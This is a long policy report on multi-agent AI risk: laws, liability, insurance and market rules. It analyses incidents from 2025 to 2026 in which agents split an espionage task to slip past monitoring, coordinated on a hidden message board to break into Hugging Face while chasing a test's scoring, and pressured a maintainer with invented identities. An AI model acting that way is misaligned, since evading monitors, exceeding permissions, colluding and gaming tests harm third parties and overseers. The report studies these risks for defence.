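California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The duty to assess risks therefore has the same high thresholds as incident reporting. The model must materially contribute to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It must also give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, escape control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed it.

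A model can contribute materially to harm without being its only cause, so harm from several developers' models can count. The examples below are invented, and the answers are inferences from the definition. Each example assumes that the agents act without meaningful human oversight.

| What happens | Is it a covered risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents from two frontier developers carry out a cyberattack together, causing $1.5 billion in damage | Yes, for each developer whose model contributed materially | The definition doesn't require a sole cause |
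| Agents at 500 companies, all running one frontier model, attack the same payment system at once, causing $3 billion in damage | Probably, for the model's developer | All the copies belong to the same model, and the attack could count as one incident |
| Agents from 200 developers each make a small contribution to a $2 billion theft | Possibly for nobody | No single contribution may be material |
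| Sales agents fix prices and cost shoppers $2 billion | Probably not | Price-fixing isn't one of the listed crimes |
| A team of smaller models steals $1.2 billion | No | None of them is a frontier model |

The last case depends on how the laws define a frontier model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ computing operations for training, including later modifications. The law applies this threshold to each model separately. If a company combines ten models that each took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, their total is twice the threshold, but each model is at only a fifth of it.

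Even when a harm would count, the duty to assess it is fairly general. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Both states also require them to summarise the assessments and their results, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. Unlike the EU Code, the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention collusion or conflict between agents, so developers have less prompting to consider them. But California's law is clearer than Europe's on unreleased models. Pistillo notes that it expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, which could include risks from several of a company's own models working together.

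Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the regulation of unreleased models, the law explicitly covers development as well as deployment, although the main disclosure duties begin at deployment. Annual outside audits also let the state check on developers. An auditor could ask whether a developer had considered other companies' agents, but would have more authority to demand an answer if the law counted harm from interactions with those agents as a covered risk.

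No federal law fills these gaps. Congress's three main proposals of late 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, had not become law by early December. If a final version defines danger by what a single model can do, it will leave out much the same harms as the state laws do.

### Should the rules start from a single model?

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that rules based on a model's properties become less effective as more of a system's abilities come from outside the model. A user can give a model more computing time, connect it to better tools or other agents, or add data that the developer never had. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. A small Qwen model matched larger reasoning models after researchers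 found a better way to combine its attempts at a problem. A rule based on training compute would not account for either improvement.

Goemans and colleagues make a similar argument about the wide use of many agents. One flawed model may be inside thousands of products, or one agent's error may set off others, and testing the model alone can't predict the combined effect. They conclude that some of these dangers fall outside current risk-management frameworks.

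Goemans and colleagues give stronger evidence for extra ability than for the risks of agents that meet by chance. One company chose Big Sleep's model and tools and could test them together, whereas two shopping assistants from different companies have no common designer. For such cases, Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on Hammond and colleagues' report, and they recommend more interaction evaluations, agent IDs and common protocols.

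Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the model still limits what the whole system can do. Many of the most impressive systems use models at or near the frontier, so regulators can reach them through the model's developer. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models remain necessary, but point out that as widely available models improve, more people will be able to build something dangerous without using the best one. The table's last example, which uses smaller models, shows the same weakness in regulating systems through frontier models.

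Developers can also object that nobody can be responsible for every later combination of agents. Goemans and colleagues agree that developers can't predict all the ways people will use their models. If ten models are in common use and several agents in a group can run the same one, each model can appear in 220 different groups of four, even before counting differences in instructions and tools. Developers couldn't meet a duty to test every group, and they would probably respond with paperwork or by restricting useful products.

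This is a good argument against unlimited responsibility, but not against testing likely combinations. Developers who follow the EU Code should already consider software into which others may integrate their model, as far as this is "reasonably foreseeable". A company that sells a purchasing agent can't foresee every tool a customer will add, but it can foresee that the agent will negotiate with sales agents, and it can buy access to the most popular ones for testing.

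Goemans and colleagues would give some of the remaining responsibility to companies that build much more capable systems on top of someone else's model. Those companies know what they have added, but regulators may struggle to identify the few that matter among so many. Nine of the eleven authors list Google DeepMind as their employer, which, as a model developer, would benefit from sharing responsibility in this way. But Goemans and colleagues also want developers to keep testing models after release and to work with outside testers, so their proposal doesn't simply shift the work to others.

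When two companies' agents interact, neither company built the combined system, so a rule for system builders doesn't settle who should assess it. The EU could start with the report that signatories already file, in which they must explain their assumptions about how others will use the model and build it into their products. The AI Office could ask them to add which outside agents they expect the model to interact with, which of those they tested it with, and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

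## Could liability, insurance or limits on deployment reduce the risk?

Duties to assess risks apply before an agent harms anyone, while liability makes somebody pay afterwards. But a company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to test its agents with other companies' agents beforehand.

### Who is at fault if nobody expected the harm?

Suppose a haulier, a warehouse and a customs broker each use an AI agent to schedule their work. The agents keep moving one another's appointments, and a $10 million shipment of medicines spoils while it waits. No agent malfunctioned, and nobody told any of them to cause a delay.

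To win a negligence case, the owner of the medicines has to show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the loss. Hammond and colleagues point out that nobody may be liable if neither the developer nor the user should have expected the harm.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes other routes to liability under American law. Anyone harmed by a defective product can sue any company in its supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. An employer can be liable for what its employees do at work, and courts could extend this to companies that control AI agents. But software resembles both a product and a service, so it's unclear which rules courts will apply.

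*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that liability rules are a poor fit for harms caused by interaction between agents. When an error spreads through a network of well-behaved agents, no single act may be close enough to the harm to count as its legal cause. When an attacker splits a task between two models, both may work as designed, so there is no defective part to sue over. Some harms show up only in statistics. For example, if collusion raises prices by 3%, one shopper's receipt is weak evidence of it.

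Published tests could gradually make negligence easier to prove. After Anthropic's August experiments, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected agents to sabotage one another on a shared machine. But this also gives developers a reason not to look for such failures, because their test results could become evidence against them. Courts or legislatures could reduce this problem by counting it as evidence of reasonable care when a developer tests how agents interact, documents the tests properly and responds to the findings.

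Lawmakers could also drop the need to prove fault. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. These can be different companies. The haulier and the warehouse could see the appointments changing, but the developer of the underlying model probably has far more money.

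For price-fixing, a better option may be unjust enrichment, which *Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses. This doctrine lets a court make a company give up profits it gained unjustly at other people's expense. The court would still have to estimate what prices would have been without collusion.

### How to divide a $10 million loss

Now suppose a court finds the haulier 20% at fault for the spoiled medicines, the warehouse 30% and the customs broker 50%. The broker is insolvent and can't pay anything.

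*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two basic liability rules. Under proportionate liability, each company owes only its own share of the loss. Under joint and several liability, any one of them may have to pay all of it, and can then try to recover some from the others.

| | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
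| Haulier pays | $2 million | $4 million |
| Warehouse pays | $3 million | $6 million |
| Broker pays | Nothing | Nothing |
| Owner of the medicines loses | $5 million | Nothing |

The right-hand column assumes that the haulier and the warehouse divide the broker's $5 million in proportion to their fault. If the owner instead collects everything from the haulier, and the law lets the haulier reclaim only the warehouse's own $3 million share, the haulier ends up paying $7 million although it was only 20% at fault.

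Some American states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant with more than half the fault. No defendant here has that much, so the owner would again lose $5 million. Even if the broker had been 60% at fault and owed the full $10 million, that wouldn't have helped.

The liability rule also affects how much the haulier would spend on testing. Suppose testing its agent with the other two would cut the chance of this accident from 10% to 5% a year. That would prevent an average of $500,000 in losses a year, but the haulier itself would save only $100,000 under proportionate liability (5% of $2 million) and $200,000 under joint and several liability (5% of $4 million). It would therefore pay for a $150,000 test only under joint and several liability. It would not pay for a $300,000 test under either rule, even though the test would prevent more in losses than it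 cost.

This assumes that the court would still blame the haulier after the test. If the test counted as reasonable care and cleared the haulier completely, the haulier would save $200,000 a year under proportionate liability and $400,000 under joint and several liability. What counts as reasonable care may therefore matter as much as how courts divide the loss.

Another advantage of joint and several liability is that it gives the haulier a reason to care whom its agent deals with. The haulier might insist that the broker test its agent and carry insurance. The drawback is that a rich company could have to pay almost the whole loss, even if it was barely at fault. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a defendant with 1% of the fault who has to pay 99% of the loss. Frontier developers would be obvious targets for lawsuits, and they might respond by refusing to serve small companies.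 Neither rule does much to make a company with few assets careful, because it can't lose more than it has.

Nguyen and colleagues favour joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, and 36% put some of the blame on the AI system itself. When these jurors learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, many moved that blame to the victim or the user. This happened in 27% to 73% of those judgments, depending on the measure used. If blame moves to a user who can't pay, the victim gets less compensation under proportionate liability, but not under joint and several liability. The study's cases involved a single AI system, and jurors might divide blame differently when several agents contribute. Rather than use joint and several liability, Colorado's 2026 law on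 automated decisions divides responsibility for discrimination between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests learning from corporate law, which holds a firm liable as a single entity instead of dividing liability among its employees. This could work for a team of agents that one company has set up. But the three scheduling agents met by chance and have no shared bank account, so a legal entity made up of them couldn't pay damages either.

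### What an insurer would need to know

Insurance can cover damages that an insolvent broker can't pay, and an insurer can charge less to companies that test their agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation memo lists insurance among the incentives for responsible behaviour.

Correlated failure makes agents hard to insure. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of their agents. Losses average $10 million a year in total, so the insurer needs at least $10,000 a year from each company. If the failures are independent, total claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If every company uses the same model and all the failures happen together, the average is the same, but all the claims come in one year out of 100, on average, and total $1 billion, which would bankrupt an insurer that had set aside $20 million.

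To tell these cases apart, the insurer would need to know which model and version each customer uses, whether there is a backup, what the agents can spend or delete, and how quickly someone can stop them. An ecosystem graph could provide some of this information. The insurer would also need to know which customers' agents deal with one another, since the haulier and the warehouse could both claim for the same accident. Past claims are a poor guide to future losses when developers replace their models every few months. The insurer could limit its payout for failures of any one model, but then customers would lack cover for the worst events. Governments have sometimes filled such gaps. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States agreed to share the largest terrorism losses with insurers.

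In 2026 insurers mostly moved to exclude AI risks. In January the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code. That definition would include most of the agents discussed here.

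Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. Some insurers have written their own exclusions. Policyholder Pulse reports that Hamilton Insurance Group has used wording that excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. An insurer might try to apply this wording even when only the other side used an AI agent.

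Companies may still have some cover under other policies. Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may pay if, for example, a logistics platform's failure disrupts a supply chain. A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and the start-up Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's underwriters in 2025. Armilla's policy pays when a system performs worse than it did when first assessed, so it is better suited to a model that starts making mistakes than to interaction failures. In the medicines example, the agents might all have been performing as well as ever.

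Public procurement, which the memo also lists, doesn't depend on courts or insurers. A public hospital that buys a scheduling agent could require the seller to test it with the agents the hospital's suppliers already use, fix any failures and keep logs. The hospital knows its suppliers, so the tests can use realistic partners, which developers often can't do before release. But a buyer mainly cares about its own results, so it may not object if its agent gets appointments by crowding out other hospitals.

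### Limits on training, and people who can intervene

The change to Opus 4.8's training gives some support to Hammond and colleagues' suggested standards against rewarding strategic behaviour and deception. After the change, the model fixed prices less often but also earned less, so developers may be reluctant to adopt such a standard voluntarily. Outsiders would find it hard to enforce, because they can't see what behaviour training rewards unless the developer discloses it.

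Hammond and colleagues also consider giving people the power to stop a system, but agents often act too fast for people to intervene. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that AI overseers flag suspicious activity, a second automated system temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts decide only the hardest or most serious cases. People keep the final decision, but the proposal depends on AI overseers that won't collude with the agents they watch.

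Companies also lose the ability to intervene if they no longer have staff who know how to do the work. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually replace human labour in critical infrastructure, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. For example, a water company would gain little from being able to shut down its AI system if none of its staff could run the pumps by hand.

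### Do smaller price steps prevent collusion?

Financial markets have rules that work without anyone having to intervene. One sets the tick size, the smallest amount by which a price can change. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cartea and colleagues for the idea that a smaller tick size may reduce algorithms' incentive to collude.

Suppose two sellers have costs of $10 per item and both charge $12. Buyers choose the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices are equal, so each seller makes $2 on half the sales, an average of $1 per buyer. If prices can change only in steps of $1, a seller that undercuts its rival has to charge $11. It then gets every buyer but makes only $1 from each, so it gains nothing. If the step is one cent, it can charge $11.99 and make $1.99 from every buyer.

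The temptation is much weaker if the rival responds immediately, because the extra profit then lasts only a moment. Software can respond very quickly. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) warns that securities dealers' algorithms may reach collusion much faster than online sellers, because they trade so often. Human cartels usually communicate, which gives investigators evidence, but algorithms may not need to communicate to collude.

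There is little evidence that the rule works in practice. Three decades ago, American share prices usually moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, and most now move in cents. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices narrowed as the steps shrank, but smaller steps would allow narrower gaps even if collusion stayed the same. Much of the research on algorithms relies on models and simulations, and even in those, collusion is hard to identify. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022) uses only prices above the competitive level as evidence of collusion, because traders who can't see their competitors' actions can't clearly punish anyone for undercutting.

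The few results from language models are mixed. In the July vending contest, GPT-5.6 Sol talked its rivals into a price and then undercut it by one cent, as the theory predicts. But Anthropic's sellers agreed on minimum prices when they had a private channel. Small price steps evidently don't stop agents from fixing prices if they can make a deal and keep to it.

### A separate economy for agents

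Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose a more ambitious limit, a "sandbox economy" in which agents trade in markets designed to be partly separate from the ordinary economy. Without this separation, they expect agents to end up trading freely in the ordinary economy, where a sudden crash among agents could spread to people and businesses.

Part of the separation could come from a currency that agents use to trade with one another. Regulated exchanges, with some human oversight, would control its conversion into ordinary money. For example, if agents held credits worth $50 million but the exchanges paid out at most $500,000 a day, a panic among agents could move only $500,000 into dollars on the first day, which would give people time to investigate before more was paid out. People who had bought credits with dollars could still lose their money if the credits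 became worthless.

Agents would also need digital credentials to take part, which the issuer could revoke if an agent broke the rules. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law might even ban transactions with unregistered agents. They recommend starting with small supervised trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity or a district's water.

A currency barrier makes the most sense when agents trade things such as computing time or data with each other. It helps much less when an agent buys office chairs, because the seller wants dollars and the buyer wants real chairs. It doesn't prevent harms that don't involve payments, such as a leaked password or a restaurant full of bookings that nobody will use. Visa and Mastercard are also moving in the opposite direction, having built schemes that let agents shop with ordinary cards.

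Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless, and that no single actor controls how sealed an agent economy is. A company that confined its agents while its rivals' agents traded freely would probably lose customers, which is the same kind of collective action problem that the restaurant assistants face.

### The objections to restrictions

People can avoid many of these limits by using open-weight models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting who can use advanced AI delays wider access only briefly. Nuclear controls had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, but Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. Their argument is strongest against limits on developing or releasing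 models, since marketplaces can still control the agents that trade there.

Judgments can also be hard to enforce across borders. If the customs broker had been solvent but based in a country that wouldn't enforce the judgment, the owner of the medicines would have been no better off than if the broker had been insolvent. Tech Policy Press suggests building on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, with maritime law as a model for international cooperation. That would take years, and countries that gain from looser rules might not join.

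Kapoor and Narayanan object that limits on companies' products take useful tools away from everyone to stop a few bad actors. The objection is weaker against a narrow rule, such as a ban on agents agreeing on prices, than against a ban on training agents together, because such training might also teach agents to settle conflicts peacefully.

### Systems that fail gradually

As an alternative, Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. One example is designing critical systems to fail gradually, as Hammond and colleagues recommend.

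A restaurant could protect itself from booking agents by charging a refundable deposit of $20 per table. A customer with one booking would hardly notice, but an agent that booked 40 tables would tie up $800 of its user's money. The restaurant wouldn't need to know which model the agent used, who made it or which country it came from. The warehouse in the medicines example could freeze appointments 24 hours in advance and keep spare cold storage, so that a scheduling conflict would delay the shipment but not spoil it.

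In critical infrastructure, it's cheaper to build in such protections early. Pendleton and colleagues warn that once AI is embedded in these systems, reversing course or fixing problems will become difficult and very expensive. They compare AI with the internet. American utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls resilience the most neglected part of the defences against AI risks and argues that it must become central. Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay gives a plausible reason for the neglect. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies and many businesses to spend money and work together, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies with much less coordination. Private money may reduce this neglect. The OpenAI Foundation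 has committed $25 billion to resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). When the foundation first announced that sum in 2025, however, it was also meant to pay for health research.

Some critics think resilience won't be enough. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become able to do things people assumed it couldn't. Krueger (2026) argues in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. If these critics are right about the danger, deposits and spare cold storage won't prevent it. But these measures would still reduce more ordinary failures, and most of them don't interfere with stricter controls on the most capable models.

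Resilience helps with sudden shocks, such as a surge of bookings or a model that stops working, but it does little about multi-agent harm that doesn't interrupt service. If AI sales agents keep prices 5% too high, shops stay open and orders still arrive. Stopping that harm depends on competition authorities noticing it and on courts being able to hold someone liable.

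## Would these measures have prevented the multi-agent incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Much of the case for these measures rests on experiments and simulations. Three incidents in 2025 and 2026, in which groups of agents targeted real organisations, allow a rough check of that case. All three involved hacking, and in each a single organisation ran all the agents, so they provide little evidence about how agents from different companies interact in a market.

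### What happened

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into some of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (The Hacker News, 2025). TechNadu's *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* reports that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign, while people chose the targets and oversaw the key steps. The attackers divided the work among several Claude agents. As Anderson explains, each part looked harmless, so the agents didn't refuse and Anthropic's monitoring didn't recognise the attack. Anthropic made the campaign public on 13 November (Fortune, 2025).

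The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of a security test. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on a software service that the agents shared. Others found it and replied, and agents came to use the service as a message board.

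Many agents were trying to find out how the test was scored, and they concluded that Hugging Face might have the answer. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but that OpenAI's customer data was not affected. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

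OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

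On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its own security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

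The institute had meant these agents to work independently, but some of them interacted. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents did reuse those accounts. The institute doesn't report any cooperation between Anthropic's agents and OpenAI's.

### Which proposals could have helped, and when

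The verdicts below are inferences from these accounts.

| Proposal | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face breach | UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior interaction test | Probably: dividing a mock attack among agents could have exposed the weakness before release | Probably: it could have shown that isolated agents look for ways to communicate | Possibly: a trial could have shown that agents could find accounts left by earlier runs |
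| Agent IDs | Little: spies would avoid identifying themselves, and Anthropic could already see their accounts | Little: the agents used other people's credentials | Some: IDs could have shown that several agents were using one account |
| Monitoring across agents | Yes, during the campaign: Anthropic hosted the model and could have combined the agents' activity | Yes, from May: agents were already leaving one another messages | Yes, from 25 July, when the unauthorised actions began |
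| Earlier disclosure | Little: the attack was over before a public warning could have helped these targets | Yes, inside OpenAI: one team's observations could have alerted another | Possibly: OpenAI already knew that its agents had coordinated |

An interaction test could have been quite simple in OpenAI's case. The company trains some models to work in teams through an official tool. After the breach, it found that agents had occasionally learned during training to communicate in other ways when they didn't have the tool, and that the serious cases became more common as training went on. A tester could have given several agents separate tasks, made some of the tasks impossible, and counted how often the agents contacted one another. The test would have needed only OpenAI's own models, so commercial secrecy would not have been an obstacle.

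OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using a shared service as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents took the service down. The security team fixed the flaw it had found and rebuilt the service, which erased the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents created a new board the next day.

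People had already seen the agents communicating, so better monitoring technology alone would not have fixed this. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board or understand its significance. A rule that unauthorised contact between agents is itself a reason to stop a test would have given staff a clear instruction in June, before anyone knew what the agents would do with the board.

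The UK institute might have benefited if OpenAI had shared what it learned sooner. By 20 July, OpenAI had found and disabled 311 repositories that agents were using to exchange messages. The unauthorised actions in the institute's test began on 25 July, but according to Anderson, OpenAI first revealed the coordination in a conference talk on 5 August. Unless OpenAI had warned them privately, the institute's testers had no particular reason to check whether agents in separate runs could find one another. They did have a more general warning, since OpenAI had announced on 21 July that its models had escaped a security test. The institute acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider giving capable models open internet access.

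Agent IDs would have done the least to prevent these incidents, and the Hugging Face breach shows that they can even help misbehaving agents, because reliable identities make harmful cooperation easier too. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents on the board began signing messages cryptographically, much as Chan and colleagues propose for IDs. METR found at least 19 agents with public keys and 429 signed messages.

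An identifier on all traffic leaving OpenAI's test systems might still have helped Hugging Face trace the attack sooner. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

Monitoring across agents looks most useful against the espionage campaign. Anderson cites a finding by Makins and colleagues that checking each agent's record separately fails when attackers divide a task among agents. Anthropic could check its agents' records together, but if the attackers had given part of the work to an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would not have seen that part.

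### The Foundation's four lessons

Anderson drew four lessons from these incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation on 26 August 2026. OpenAI and METR published their full accounts of the Hugging Face breach the same day, so readers can check what he wrote against them.

Anderson's best-supported lesson is that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups. The espionage campaign is direct evidence, because a set of harmless-looking tasks added up to an attack. But he calls his claims about Hugging Face "somewhat speculative", because OpenAI had weakened the usual safeguards and he didn't know how much alignment training the models had received. METR's findings strengthen his case, because it concluded that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

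Anderson also warns that many copies of a model can turn bad together in a particular situation, even if they behave well elsewhere. METR found that of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. This is good evidence that the agents' behaviour was correlated, but it doesn't show that they persuaded one another. Copies of one model with similar impossible tasks might have made the same choice separately. Anderson's claim that such sudden turns could become an existential danger is a forecast. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that it is currently fairly easy for developers to prevent bad ideas from spreading between agents.

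The weakest of the four claims is that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals. Anderson reasons that an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it is more likely to recruit others. He calls the evidence from Hugging Face mixed. The agents there kept to the modest goal of passing their test. He considers his idea that a group's goals grow over time even more speculative. He also argues that attempts to remove such groups will leave the most persistent ones, and points out that the message board came back after OpenAI erased it. But agents in new runs created the second board, so it isn't a clear case of one group surviving.

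Anderson argues that training agents to avoid one kind of failure can make another more likely. There is evidence for this. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in teamwork, and Anthropic traced its models' cartels partly to training against hostile agents. The effects of larger-scale training of this kind are still unknown.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that refused to take part, and some that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. This corrects Anderson's claim that there was no evidence of any agent trying to stop the group. However, none of these agents told a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered reporting what was happening.

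### Would ordinary precautions have been enough?

A sceptic could argue that these facts don't call for new multi-agent measures, because OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. In its first statement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". Anderson writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled its monitoring, while OpenAI says only that its monitors of models' written reasoning didn't run on these tests.

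OpenAI has since tried to estimate how much difference its usual precautions would have made. The instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT can reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

The test contributed to the problem. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI could have removed the broken tasks, turned on the monitors and isolated the agents properly without knowing anything about group behaviour.

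Much the same applies to the UK institute, which allowed internet access, ran the test with the developers' filters switched off and had no monitoring designed for it. Some of its tasks were also misconfigured. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks."

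This argument is strong, but OpenAI's estimates probably overstate how effective its precautions would have been. OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from this incident, an advantage July's monitors would have lacked. METR's investigation didn't cover how well the safeguards would have worked. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June.

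Limited evidence suggests that agents influenced one another. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Many gave more than one reason, but most had a motive of their own. METR used AI to classify the reasons and had no time to check the results in detail.

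In some cases, other agents swayed an agent that had doubts about an action. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Another held back because it had no permission to harm real systems, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. But in another case, an agent asked whether it should email a real person to get access to some data, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering.

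The evidence is stronger that sharing discoveries made the attack worse. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone. The same agent later found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds of agents were using it or trying to get further in. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked. An agent working alone would have had no reason to do that, because its run would have ended before it could use the information.

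A made-up example shows why sharing matters even when each agent is fairly safe. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents, and each has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into an outside system by itself. On average, 100 would get in. If ordinary precautions make this 100 times less likely, the expected number falls to one, but there is still a 63% chance that at least one agent gets in (assuming their chances are independent). If the agents share a message board, a single success could give all 20,000 access instead of just one.

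Nobody has published an experiment that gives the same agents the same tasks with and without a way to communicate, so how much the board mattered is still unsettled. On the present evidence, precautions for individual agents would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach, and developers should start with them because they also prevent many other failures. If those precautions failed, limits on communication would stop one agent's success from spreading.

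The sceptic's argument is much weaker for the espionage campaign. The attackers used a commercial product, not a test model with its safeguards removed, and they got past its protections by dividing the work into parts that looked harmless. Stricter checks on each request might have stopped more of the campaign, but they would also have blocked more legitimate security work.

### What the organisations changed afterwards

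OpenAI made the largest changes, most of which apply to agents individually. It isolated its test systems more strictly. It also now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning during training and testing if the model has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

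Three of its plans do concern interaction:

- Unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs will be one of the triggers for escalating an incident.
- New training will teach models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.
- OpenAI will expand its training and evaluations for interactions between agents, including over channels where nobody has verified who is speaking.

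The escalation rule addresses the June mistake most directly. But OpenAI described all three as work in progress and didn't announce a limit that a model would have to meet before release. Training models to distrust one another could also go too far. An agent that ignores every unofficial message would have ignored the "GO", but also the objection to emailing a stranger.

OpenAI's plan relies heavily on AI monitors, which could share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. METR's experience supports this advice. It had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. It found that its AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One failed to make clear that a misleadingly labelled code change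 was malicious.

After the espionage campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts involved and added defences to flag similar attacks, according to The Hacker News. If those defences still judge each agent separately, attackers could again divide their work among agents. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would investigate the UK institute's findings with the institute. OpenAI promised to help strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests.

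The UK institute is tightening controls on internet access, adding monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checking that agents can solve each task as intended. It is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour. Tighter network controls should make it harder for agents in separate runs to find one another, but none of the changes it has announced specifically addresses contact between agents.
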